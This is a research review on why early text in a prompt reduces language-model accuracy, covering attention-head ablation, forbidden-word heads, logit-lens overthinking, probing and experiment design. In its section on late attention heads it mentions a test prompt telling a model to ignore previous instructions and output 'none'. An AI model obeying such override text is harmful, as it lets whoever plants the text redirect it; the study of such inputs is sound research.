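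Each prompt placed a true but irrelevant statement before the sentence to be completed, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer in the context. Recovery is the margin gained by removing heads divided by the margin lost by adding the context, so a recovery of 1 means that the removal fully offset the loss. Every set in the table contains 80 heads.

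| How Zheng and Shi chose the heads | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Search over all relations together | 1.46 |
| Search on the relation being tested | 1.40 |
| Heads that separate searches rarely selected | 0.08 |
| Random heads | −0.09 |
| Random heads from the same layers | −0.32 |

Recovery above 1 means that removing the heads did more than undo the context's effect. Removing them apparently also raised the margin by about 1 when there was no context. Subtracting that from the average gain of 4.9 leaves about 3.9, almost exactly the drop the context had caused.

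A mask learned on one relation worked best on that relation, but average recovery was still 0.84 on relations from a different semantic group. The shared search and each separate search had an average of 33 of their 80 heads in common, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 heads from the shared search appeared in at least one separate search, but this is weaker evidence of overlap, because 19 random sets of 80 would be expected to include about 63 of them.

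Removing the shared set of heads found by a combined search may also do less harm than removing sets chosen for single relations. Without context, the intact model ranked the correct answer among its top three words for 82.9% of a separate collection of facts. The figure was 84.1% after removing the shared set and averaged 78.5% after removing the single-relation sets. But on tasks that required learning invented pairings from the prompt, removing the shared set reduced how often the correct answer appeared in the top ten from 66.9% to 61.0%, although the share ranked first did not change.

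Zheng and Shi then tried a gentler intervention on 100 prompts. They replaced the heads' outputs at the last position with the outputs the same heads had produced without the context, rather than setting them to zero. This recovered 60% of the lost margin, compared with 6.5% for rarely selected heads. It reduced support for the word from the context and increased support for the correct answer. So the context had also weakened the heads' contribution to the correct answer, which is consistent with some attention competition. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results in the main tests, but Zheng and Shi tested no larger models.

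### Attention that interferes with recall

Early text could also block recall at the subject of the question, before the possible answers compete. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) found evidence of this in models that accept both text and images.

Paraselli and colleagues opened each prompt with a false claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. The prompt then asked a question about the subject, which it either named again or showed in a picture. The researchers kept only the facts that a model could recall from both the name and the picture without the false claim. The table shows how often each model still gave the stored answer when asked who had created an artwork.

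| Model | Artwork named | Artwork pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.6% | 37.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1% | 6.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 25.9% | 74.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 37.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 24.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.5% | 24.5% |

When asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer 2.2% of the time when the building was named and 83.0% of the time when it was pictured. For birth years, however, the rates for names and pictures were nearly the same in most models. The model was instructed to use both the context and its own knowledge, so following the false claim in the context was not clearly a mistake.

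To find out where the difference arose, Paraselli and colleagues intervened on the smallest model from each family. They compared the log-probability of the stored answer with that of the answer in the context. First they removed the feed-forward output at the positions of the name or picture, five layers at a time. Removing it from early or middle layers shifted the models strongly towards the context's answer when the subject was a picture, but much less when the subject was a name. Those layers apparently contributed little support for the stored answer after a name.

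Paraselli and colleagues then left the feed-forward layers in place but stopped the positions of the name, though not the rest of the prompt, from attending to the false claim. This moved the models strongly back towards the stored answer. Most of that shift disappeared when they also restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run, in which the name could attend to the claim. So the claim had acted largely by changing the feed-forward outputs. The same steps had little effect when the subject was a picture.

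A model may need many layers to work out what a picture shows, and by then the feed-forward layers that recall facts may already have added the stored answer. To test this, Paraselli and colleagues took the picture's hidden states from a later layer and inserted them at the first layer, so that the model processed them again. The models then gave the stored answer less often, at a rate that eventually came close to the rate for names. When the false claim used a picture of the subject and the question used a name, the models gave the stored answer more often.

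The measure only compares two answers, so it does not show whether restoring the feed-forward outputs removes support for the stored answer or adds support for the answer in the context. Removing those outputs had only a limited effect after a name. This favours the first explanation, because removing layers that strongly promoted the context's answer should have had a larger effect. When attention was blocked, fewer than 10% of replies matched neither answer, so the intervention did not simply break the models' ability to do the task, though it may have damaged other abilities that this check does not cover.

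Randomly chosen heads are a less natural control here because the intervention blocks every head's attention from one stretch of text to another. The picture version is a useful comparison because blocking the same kind of attention there changed little. Blocking attention to a neutral sentence of the same length would be a more direct control for names.

Model size alone does not determine whether recall weakens. Gemma-3-27B had almost no gap between names and pictures, and the interventions suggested that the false claim suppressed recall for both. But the larger Qwen and Ministral models still had gaps for artworks.

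These findings are consistent with those of Kukreja and colleagues, who found that an unrelated passage left the associations at the subject's position effectively unchanged. Paraselli and colleagues instead used passages that made a false claim about the subject of the question. A passage about computers contains nothing the model could connect with "Germany", whereas "The Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo" is about the tower itself. Blocked recall is therefore a plausible explanation for the effects of contradictory text, but a poor default explanation for the effects of unrelated text.

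### An opening that forbids the answer

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2 chat models to complete sentences truthfully with one word, but not to use a particular word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", they forbade either the correct answer, "California", or a wrong one, such as "Florida".

In Llama-2-7B, forbidding the correct answer reduced its odds more than 1,000-fold on average, compared with forbidding a wrong answer. The effect is this large partly because Wang and colleagues kept only facts that the model usually got right when a wrong answer was forbidden, and for which forbidding the correct answer cut its odds at least 100-fold.

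They divided the 7B model into 1,057 components: its attention heads, its feed-forward layers and the initial representation of the text. In a technique called patching, they then ran the prompt that forbade "Florida" but replaced the outputs of selected components at the last position with their outputs from the prompt that forbade "California". Replacing just 35 components (28 heads and 7 feed-forward layers) reproduced the full suppression. The other 1,022 added no net suppression. This is some evidence that not just any 35 components would work, although it is not a test of random sets.

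The 13B model needed 36 components and the 70B model 34, so a similarly small number was enough across a tenfold range of model size. The components may not work the same way in each model, however. Even within the 7B model, Wang and colleagues found considerable variety among the heads and could not fully explain how any one of them directed its attention.

A head's attention to the forbidden word was an unreliable guide to its importance. The ten most important heads gave the word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.86% for the remaining heads. But the twelfth most important component was a head that gave it only 0.04%, and another head gave it 8.4% yet had almost no effect on the answer.

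Wang and colleagues also found that a harmless mention of an answer could suppress it. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, Llama-2-7B completed the sentence about the bridge with "California" 96.3% of the time. When they changed "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California", the probability of "California" fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the most likely answer.

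Patching the most important head back to its output from the original prompt raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%. Patching the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and also patching four feed-forward layers raised it to 94.3%. The model still had the fact, and a few components accounted for nearly the whole drop. The heads that normally suppress a forbidden word had suppressed the wrong one, so mentioning the answer in the early text made it less likely, which is the reverse of contextual entrainment.

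The same wording also worked on the 13B model. Wang and colleagues did not find a version that worked on the 70B model, but they had analysed its heads much less closely. The example shows that this kind of suppression is possible, but they built it by hand after studying heads that attended preferentially to the word "California", so it is not evidence that such suppression is common.

### A setting for context or prior knowledge

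Some interventions change whether a model relies on its context or its memory, regardless of the fact involved. Jin and colleagues (2024) identified separate heads that retrieve information from each source, and found that removing them could shift a model's preference between the two.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a single setting that controls whether a model answers from the context or from its prior knowledge. They gave models a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and told them which to use. After extra training on this task, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 answered correctly 85% to 95% of the time.

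In one layer of each model, a one-dimensional subspace (a single direction in the hidden state) encoded the choice of source. Changing the state's value along this direction could switch the answer between England and France. The same direction also worked in models of the same family that had not had the extra training. This fits a changed reading of the task, because the model can express either answer and the value along the direction affects which source it uses.

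However, controlling the choice this way does not show that a persona or an unrelated passage acts through the same direction. An experimenter could test that by measuring the value along the direction with and without the early text, then resetting it to the value without the text while leaving the text in the prompt. If this restored the correct answer, the early text probably acted through that direction.

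### Repetition in base and assistant models

Early text can also support the right answer, and the heads involved may differ between base and assistant models. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) asked 15 models to classify words as living or nonliving. Each target word appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words between appearances, and the earlier answers stayed in the prompt. Psychologists use the term "repetition priming" for the effect of earlier exposure to a word on later responses to it.

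By the fourth appearance, the log-probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one had risen by 5.0 to 6.9 in the seven base models. The gain did not depend on how many words came between appearances. Most of the assistant models gained less, and in most of them the gain shrank as the number of words between appearances increased. Repetition made two of them, including Qwen2.5-14B, less accurate in their preferences.

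Ren and Wang ranked heads by how well their attention to earlier appearances predicted this gain, then removed the top ten. In the base versions, the gain fell from 6.89 to 2.62 for Llama 3 8B and from 5.52 to 1.84 for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing random heads left gains of 6.12 and 5.21, so the chosen heads did contribute. In the assistant versions, removing the chosen heads barely changed the gain, which went from 2.05 to 1.97 for Llama and from 2.31 to 2.14 for Qwen.

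Ren and Wang conclude that base models reuse earlier information more automatically, while assistant models filter it through later processing. Their evidence about assistant models is weakened by how they chose heads, which was to rank them by the relationship between attention to earlier appearances and priming. The correlations were below 0.12 in assistant models, so the ranking may have missed the heads that mattered for priming. A mask trained directly on the priming effect would be a fairer test.

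The priming effect also combines the effects of repeating the word and repeating its correct label, because the prompt repeated both. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier labels with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of their gain, so most of the effect depended on earlier answers that the model could copy. In seven of the eight assistant models, the same change made repetition harmful on average, with declines of 1.26 to 4.84. The dots may have made the prompt look like a different task, and it is not clear which heads were responsible.

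The difference between base and assistant models does not extend to all forms of copying. Liu and Chu found almost equal entrainment in the two versions of each model, and removing the heads they shared reduced it in both. The tests also do not show how heads contribute to priming in larger assistant models, because Ren and Wang removed heads only from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The Qwen assistant in which repetition became harmful had 14 billion.

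## Reading unused knowledge from hidden states

Switching off attention heads shows which parts of a model change an answer, but not whether the hidden states contained the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. To look for it, researchers train a probe on the hidden states or decode an answer from a middle layer.

### Two ways to read a hidden state

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has recalled which continent a city is in. They run thousands of prompts about cities, record the hidden state $h$ at the last position after a chosen layer, and label each one with the right continent $c$. A typical probe then learns a list of weights $w_c$ and a single number $b_c$ for each continent, while the model itself stays fixed:

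$$P(c\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_c\cdot h+b_c)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k\cdot h+b_k)}$$

If the probe predicts the right continent for cities that were not in its training data, the hidden states contain information about the continent, and a weighted sum can extract it.

Middle-layer decoding, often called the logit lens, needs no training. A model normally turns only its last hidden state into logits, by rescaling it and multiplying it by a fixed matrix $W$. The logit lens applies the same steps to the hidden state $h_k$ after an earlier layer $k$:

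$$\ell^{(k)}=W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_k)$$

The logit lens gives the logits a model would produce if the layers after a chosen layer added nothing to the hidden state. For example, a 32-layer model might favour "Berlin" after layer 20 and "Munich" after layer 32.

The logit lens is the stricter test because it finds an answer only if the hidden state already holds it in the form the model uses to choose words. It can therefore miss an answer that later layers would still have to convert into that form.

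Both methods require access to hidden states, so the evidence of unused knowledge in closed models such as GPT-5 remains behavioural. The largest models in the studies below have about 20 billion parameters.

### Wrong examples at the start of a prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the logit lens to follow a model's answer from layer to layer. They began each prompt with up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as sorting news stories by topic, and ended it with an item for the model to classify. In one version all the example labels were correct, and in another they were all wrong in a consistent way, so that every business story might be labelled "Sports". They tested 11 models on 14 datasets. The models had 410 million to 20 billion parameters and included GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and three models trained to follow instructions.

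GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower after 40 wrong examples than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the label that the wrong examples implied twice as often as it did with no examples, so it was following the pattern in the examples, not just making random errors.

In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples. The two accuracies then separated sharply, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to keep rising with correct examples and to fall with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues call this fall overthinking, because the model would have done better by stopping early. With wrong examples, GPT-J was more accurate after layer 16 than after its last layer on 15 of 16 tasks (the 14 datasets and two toy tasks). Llama-2-7B was more accurate after layer 19 than after its last layer on all 16.

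The evidence is weaker for some of the other models. Four of them, including three from the Pythia family, did better when stopped early on only 11 of the 16 tasks. If stopping early made no difference, stopping at any given layer would still have about a 10% chance of doing at least that well. The stopping layer also varied from model to model, and Halawi and colleagues apparently chose it after seeing the results.

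They also corrected the scores for each model's bias towards particular labels. On a task with two labels, an answer counted as correct if the right label was more probable than its median probability across the dataset, even if the wrong label was more probable. Without this correction, accuracy in the early layers was noisier and occasionally no better than guessing, although stopping early still often helped. The middle layers therefore contained information that favoured the right answer but would not always have made the model give it.

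That information seems to have come partly from what the model had learned about the labels in training. Despite the wrong examples, stopping early gave better-than-chance accuracy when film reviews were labelled "Positive" and "Negative", but not when they were labelled "A" and "B", because training could not have taught the model which letter meant a good review.

### How much the late attention heads explain

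Halawi and colleagues then switched off parts of the later layers in three models. The table shows average accuracy on the 14 datasets.

| Model | Correct examples | Wrong examples | Wrong examples, late attention heads off | Wrong examples, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) | 54.2% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 61.7% | 45.2% | 44.4% | 46.1% |

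Switching off the late attention heads recovered about a third of the lost accuracy in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and none in GPT-NeoX. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the small changes in GPT-NeoX could be chance. Too few heads may have been switched off in that model, since only those after layer 32 were, whereas stopping after layer 27 beat the full model on 14 of 16 tasks. In GPT-J, switching off the late feed-forward layers instead raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, so the attention heads were the main source of the recoverable loss.

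To find out which heads mattered, Halawi and colleagues used a toy task of sorting words into vegetables, sports and animals. If the examples label tomatoes and garlic as "sport", some heads attend to those labels when the model processes "beet". Removing the five GPT-J heads that showed this pattern most strongly narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets, almost as much as removing all the heads after layer 16 (40%). It lowered accuracy after correct examples by only about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads made little difference and sometimes widened the gap.

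On the toy task, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, while random sets of five averaged about zero. This is output competition, similar to the effect of the copying heads that Niu and colleagues removed. But setting the five heads to zero left more than half of the gap. Other components may cause the rest, or zeroing the heads may have disturbed the model enough to hide part of the benefit.

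The model may have been right to follow the examples. A person who saw 40 stories relabelled in the same way might well conclude that the relabelling was part of the task. The late layers could be using the copying heads to carry out this changed reading of the task. Halawi and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on GPT-NeoX in which the prompt opened with an instruction to ignore previous instructions and output "none". Stopping after layer 20 again gave better answers than running the full model.

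Belrose and colleagues (2023) refined the logit lens by training a translation step for each layer. They found overthinking in more models, including the small open model BLOOM-560M.

### Late heads that support useful abilities

Following strange examples is sometimes the right response. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", then asked for 3+3, where the pattern made 7 the right answer. After 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B got 86% of such questions right.

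Ye and colleagues traced the extra 1 to six attention heads. When they replaced those heads' outputs with the ones the same heads produced when the examples were ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The model could evidently still do ordinary addition, and the six heads added the adjustment shown in the examples. In Llama-2-7B, the corresponding heads were in layers 29 to 31 of 32.

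The same six Gemma heads contributed to other tasks, including a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, a multiple-choice test in which the model had to give the letter after the correct answer's, and addition in base 8. Ye and colleagues therefore warn that switching off heads like those in *Overthinking the Truth* to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities.

The warning is based on a resemblance between the two kinds of head, since Ye and colleagues did not test the heads from GPT-J. Some of the abilities are also weak. On two-digit base-8 sums whose answers differ from the base-10 ones, Gemma was right only 14% to 16% of the time, and it got none right after the heads' contribution was removed. But the small loss that Halawi and colleagues measured after correct examples is not good evidence that removing heads is safe, because their datasets contained only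 classification tasks. A test of side effects would need to include tasks where the model must learn an unusual rule from the prompt.

### Locating information in a long prompt

The facts in the classification tests came largely from training. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied facts supplied in the prompt. In one task, the prompt held 100 pairs of long random codes, and the model had to return the second code of a pair when given the first. In the other, the prompt held 30 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. The study used assistant-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

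Lu and colleagues placed the relevant pair or document at 11 different points in the prompt. For each layer, they trained a separate probe on the hidden state at the last position to identify which of the 11 points held the pair or document. Guessing would be right 9% of the time. The training and test prompts used different pairs and documents, so the probes could not succeed by memorising their content.

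The best probe was more accurate than the model's own answers at every point in the prompt, in both tasks. On the random codes, it was almost perfect even where the model often returned a wrong code or replied that the prompt did not contain the right one. Lu and colleagues describe the models as knowing but not telling. They show the size of the gap in graphs but do not give numbers for it.

This overstates what the probe found, which was the location of the relevant item and not its content. Returning a code also requires copying 32 characters without a mistake. A model that located the right pair every time and copied each character correctly 99% of the time would return only 72% of the codes correctly. Copying errors alone could therefore produce a small gap. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a document's location is different from being able to cite from it.

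Still, the result helps narrow down the cause of a wrong answer. To identify the relevant pair, the model has to match the code in the question with one of the 100 in the prompt. A simple probe that sees only the last hidden state could hardly do that matching itself. So when the probe succeeds but the answer is wrong, the model has probably found the right part of the prompt and failed later. This makes it less likely that competing text kept the model from finding the evidence, although attention competition could still disrupt the copying.

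When the relevant item was in the middle of the prompt, probes could read its location only from later layers. In the document task, probe accuracy for middle items also declined after its peak. Lu and colleagues repeated that task with 35 to 50 documents and found that the model answered correctly less often when probe accuracy peaked in a later layer. Late retrieval may leave too few layers to turn the information into an answer. But a document that is hard to identify for some other reason could also produce both a late peak and a wrong answer.

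They also applied the logit lens to the document task in Llama. Support for the first token of the right answer peaked just before the last layer and then fell. When the relevant document came last in the prompt, support rose most in the middle layers but was lowest after the last layer. This looks like the overthinking that Halawi and colleagues found, but the model may have begun its reply with another word, such as "The". Neither task had a version without the surrounding text, so these experiments concern the use of long prompts in general and do not measure suppression by early context.

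### Forbidden words after a delay

People told not to think of a white bear can think of it more, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for the same effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. A typical prompt asked for a text about farm animals, told the model not to mention sheep, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The researchers then measured the probability that the next word would be "sheep".

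Mann and colleagues compared this probability with its average after the longest stretches of other text. They counted any excess as rebound and found it in every model except GPT-OSS-20B, which showed little or none. They conclude that a prohibition makes models more likely to produce the forbidden word.

The comparison does not establish a rebound. Any recent mention of "sheep" can make the word more probable through contextual entrainment, and this effect could fade as more text follows. An instruction to include "sheep" might therefore produce the same pattern. Evidence of a rebound would require the word to be more probable after being forbidden than after an ordinary mention at the same distance. The added text also changes what comes immediately before the measured word, which can easily affect its probability. Mann and colleagues also claim that longer text strengthens the rebound,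 but their measure defines the average rebound after the longest text as zero.

They also switched off the heads of Llama-3-8B one at a time. Some heads had been lowering the forbidden word's probability, and others had been raising it. The heads that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17. One would expect this if the model contains both copying heads and heads that suppress a forbidden word, like those described in *Forbidden Facts*.

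### Forbidden concepts in the hidden states

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared prohibiting a concept with mentioning it ordinarily. They used 17 concepts and 136 requests, such as "Describe an arctic environment." They left each request unchanged, added an instruction to include the concept (a white bear in this example), or added one of several prohibitions. An indirect prohibition told the model not to allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions, without naming the bear. A probe then scored from 0 to 1 how strongly the hidden states indicated the concept. The table gives the averages over all layers.

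| Model | Concept absent | Described and forbidden | Named and requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The forbidden concept scored lower than the requested one in all three models, though far higher than an absent concept. A rebound would require it to score higher than the requested one, so Ramnauth and Scassellati do not claim a rebound. The gap between the last two columns may not come from the prohibition, because the prohibition described the concept while the request named it. When the prohibition also used the name, the gap nearly closed. At the positions of the concept's words in Llama, the scores in the last layer were 0.85 for a forbidden concept, 0.87 for a requested one and 0.26 for an absent one.

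The one large exception was at the last position in layer 3 of Llama, where a forbidden concept scored 0.67 and a requested one 0.37. The wording of the prompts could explain this, since early layers tend to reflect nearby text and "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" does not.

A word's absence from the output doesn't imply that the concept is absent from the hidden states, which is useful for the study of suppression. But much of what the probe detected may have been the prompt's own words. In Llama, at the positions of the concept's words, a forbidden concept scored 0.58 higher than an absent one at layer 0, presumably before any attention or feed-forward layer had run, and 0.59 higher at the last layer. In Mistral, the effect peaked at layer 0 even with indirect prohibitions, so words such as "arctic" and "mammal" were apparently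 enough to raise the probe's score. Both results could occur without the model keeping the forbidden concept active in order to avoid it.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also argue that forbidden concepts leak into the output. They scored how close each text was in meaning to the concept. The average score was 0.275 with no prohibition and 0.284 when the prompt forbade the concept by name, a small but statistically significant difference. But the average was 0.299 when the prompt forbade something unrelated, such as flowers. The rise is therefore not specific to forbidding the concept, and any added prohibition might cause it.

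They excluded texts that broke the prohibition, which complicates this comparison because it presumably removed some of the texts closest in meaning to the concept. It also guaranteed the reported 0% rate of explicit mentions. Of 408 texts written under a direct prohibition, 33 are missing from the results. If all 33 mentioned the concept, the model broke the prohibition 8% of the time, whereas it mentioned the concept 10% of the time when nothing forbade it.

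### Whether the probe or the model did the work

A successful probe may recover information that doesn't affect the model's answer, as Fedzechkina and colleagues' probes did with object colours. The probe may also have learned the task itself. For example, a probe trained to identify a landmark's country could learn to associate hidden states containing "Eiffel" with France. It would then succeed even if early text had stopped the model from recalling where the tower is.

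Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, address the second objection. Researchers assign labels to words at random and train the same kind of probe to predict them. The model can't have encoded those labels, so the probe can only memorise them. If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 93% on the random one, its success is weak evidence about the model. A score of 60% on the random task would make the 95% more convincing. Testing the landmark probe only on landmarks absent from its training data would also help, because memorising a link between "Eiffel" and France would then not improve its score.

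Conditional probing, from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measures what a hidden state adds to a simpler source of information, such as the words of the prompt. It trains one probe on the baseline $B$ together with the hidden state $h$, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state. The result is the difference in performance:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;h])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

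Suppose a probe scores 70% from the words alone, 68% from the hidden state alone and 85% from both (the numbers are invented). Conditional probing compares the score from both with the score from the words alone, which shows that the hidden state adds 15 percentage points. Comparing the first two scores directly would suggest that the hidden state contains nothing new.

The choice between direct comparison and conditional probing can change a conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues studied how well two layers of ELMo, an older language model, encode parts of speech. Comparing each layer directly with the input word representations gave the first layer an advantage of 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent decline between layers. In RoBERTa, another older model, part-of-speech information that was not available from the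 input also lasted into much deeper layers than the direct comparison suggested.

The natural baseline for the white-bear experiment would be the layer 0 representations. If the later hidden states added little to them, the probe's high scores would mainly show that the prompt contained words related to the bear.

Establishing that the model uses the information requires a causal edit, in which researchers change the hidden state and observe the answer. Control tasks and conditional probing cannot establish this. Researchers could remove the direction that a probe uses to identify Berlin as the answer. If the logit of "Berlin" stayed the same, the model was probably not relying on that direction, although it might hold the same information elsewhere. They could also strengthen the direction in a prompt where early text had led to a wrong answer. If the model then answered "Berlin", the later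 layers would at least be able to use the information in that form.

Halawi and colleagues ran a causal test of this broader kind, because removing five heads changed the answers and removing five random heads did not. Lu and colleagues made no such edits, and Ramnauth and Scassellati say that the causal role of the forbidden concepts remains open. Editing hidden states, like switching off heads, can push the model outside its normal range. Limiting the change to the range found across ordinary prompts reduces that risk, and an equally large change in a random direction serves as a control.

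## Designing a test that separates attention competition from loss of knowledge

No single test distinguishes all six explanations for a drop in accuracy, but an experimenter can distinguish far more of them by running several tests on the same questions.

Suppose a model answers general-knowledge questions worse after a framing, which is the early text being tested, such as a persona or a story. For example, a prompt might tell a 300-token story about a beer festival in Munich and then ask for the capital of Germany. The model stores the answer in its weights, so the text needed for the task is the question. If the prompt supplied the fact, the needed text would be the sentence that states it. Several steps of the experiment change attention inside the model, so it requires a model with open weights.

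### Selecting questions the model can answer

The experimenter first finds out which questions the model can answer without any earlier context. One correct answer is weak evidence, since it may be a lucky guess. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of correctly answering each of 600 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 400. If the experimenter asked each question once and kept those the model got right, about 690 would remain, including 120 from the weaker group. If the experimenter asked those 690 again, still without earlier context, the model would get only about 84% right. The score would fall because some of the first answers were lucky, an effect called regression to the mean.

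Requiring five correct answers out of five would keep about 465 questions, nearly all from the stronger group. If the attempts were independent, accuracy on these questions in a new run would be 95%. The five attempts should use different wordings, because a model that always picks its most probable token gives the same answer to the same prompt.

The selection run can't serve as the baseline, because the experimenter kept only the questions that the model answered correctly every time in that run. A strict filter also limits the conclusions to facts the model knows well. The experimenter can keep a second group of questions that the model gets right 60% to 90% of the time, to cover facts that early text may suppress more easily.

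### Changing and moving the early text

The baseline is a new run that replaces the framing with the same number of tokens of neutral filler in the same place. The filler must stay visible to the model, because hiding it leaves a gap in positions that can itself harm performance. Random words, one of the fillers Liu used, are a good choice, and a second version can use unrelated prose. If accuracy falls after unrelated prose but not after random words, length is unlikely to be the cause. The experiment also needs several framings, because results from one story might depend on its particular details.

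The experimenter then puts the framing after the question, followed by a short cue such as "Answer:". Because of the causal mask, the question's hidden states can no longer depend on the framing. If accuracy recovers, the framing probably lowered it by changing those states, as blocked recall predicts. Recovery doesn't completely rule out that the framing changed how the model interpreted the task, because a story may also look less like a document to answer from when it follows the question. The filler also has to move after the question, since the question is now further from the answer.

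The experimenter can easily run two more versions, one without the framing and one that keeps it but restates the question at the end. They can also test a sentence such as "Answer from general knowledge", which clarifies the task without repeating the question.

If the model reasons before answering, the experimenter should count the reasoning tokens and repeat the comparison with reasoning switched off. If the framing then hurts performance no more than filler does, shortened reasoning is a likely explanation for the earlier drop.

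### Measuring attention on the question

The experimenter should next measure the share of attention that the last position gives to the question, once after the filler and once after the framing. They should use other questions to choose which heads to measure, and report the share with and without the attention sink. If the framing leaves the share unchanged, attention competition in those heads is unlikely. A fall in the share is consistent with attention competition, but it may not hurt the model's answer.

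Researchers disagree about how much attention weights explain. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with an attention layer. One network gave much of its attention to the word "waste" when it classified a film review as negative, but a very different set of weights, which favoured words such as "was", produced almost the same prediction. Attention weights also correlated only modestly with a measure of how sensitive the prediction was to each word, with an average correlation of about 0.37 on one set of film reviews.

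Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained network had produced those alternative weights. They also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. To test whether the tasks needed attention, they trained networks that had to attend equally to every word. The F1 score on a news-sorting task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the attention pattern there could explain very little. On a task identifying diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. A later paper, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), concludes that theory has not settled the dispute.

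These networks were much simpler than a modern language model, but the even-attention test is still useful. The experimenter can make the chosen heads attend evenly across the filler prompt. If the model still answers as well as before, either those heads' attention pattern doesn't matter for the task or other heads can compensate for the change.

### Restoring the lost attention

To test whether the lost attention matters, the experimenter restores it while leaving the framing in the prompt. Adding a number $\beta$ to the scores of the question's tokens changes the question's share from $a$ to

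$$a'=\frac{a e^{\beta}}{a e^{\beta}+1-a}$$

If a head gives the question 25% of its attention after filler and 10% after the framing, a $\beta$ of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, restores the share to 25%. The experimenter should not raise it further, because extra attention to the question might improve answers after any text.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods that change attention to make models follow instructions. In selected heads, PASTA reduces the attention weight of all text except the instruction. SpotLight guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention in every head, and InstABoost adds a fixed amount to the instruction's attention scores in every head. SpotLight's target share is closest to what this experiment needs, but SpotLight changes every head, which leaves no other heads to use as a control.

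Researchers also choose heads in different ways. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) uses a small calibration set to find heads that already attend to the relevant text, and changes about a quarter of the heads in each layer it steers. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) looks for heads whose key vectors for a piece of text change when the question makes that text relevant. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) measures how much each head contributes directly to the output logits. The last seems safest for this experiment because it selects heads by their effect on the answer rather than by their attention.

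The experimenter should change the chosen heads together. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) reports that steering only one head or layer gave widely varying results, mostly worse than no steering. A failed attempt with one head is therefore weak evidence against attention competition.

Random heads control for the general effects of changing attention, but intervening on them may itself do harm. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, steering a random half of the heads caused collapse about 17 times as often as steering the chosen heads. Steering only the rejected heads gave even worse results, sometimes worse than no steering. Part of a gap between chosen and random heads can therefore come from the damage caused by steering the random ones. Each random set should match the chosen set in the number of heads, their layers and the amount of attention moved, and the experimenter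 should also compare it with no intervention.

Raising the question's share of attention also takes attention from other text. If the framing loses attention, the heads may copy less from the story, so the answer "Berlin" could recover because "Munich" has less support. Two further versions separate these effects. The first moves attention from the sink to the question, leaving the framing's share unchanged. The second moves attention from the framing to the sink, leaving the question's share unchanged. Recovery only in the first version favours attention competition, and recovery only in the second favours output competition.

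### Testing the effect in both directions

This part of the experiment is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. The aspirin also affects their health, so the drug has both a direct effect and an indirect one through the aspirin. Here, the framing corresponds to the drug and reduced attention corresponds to the aspirin.

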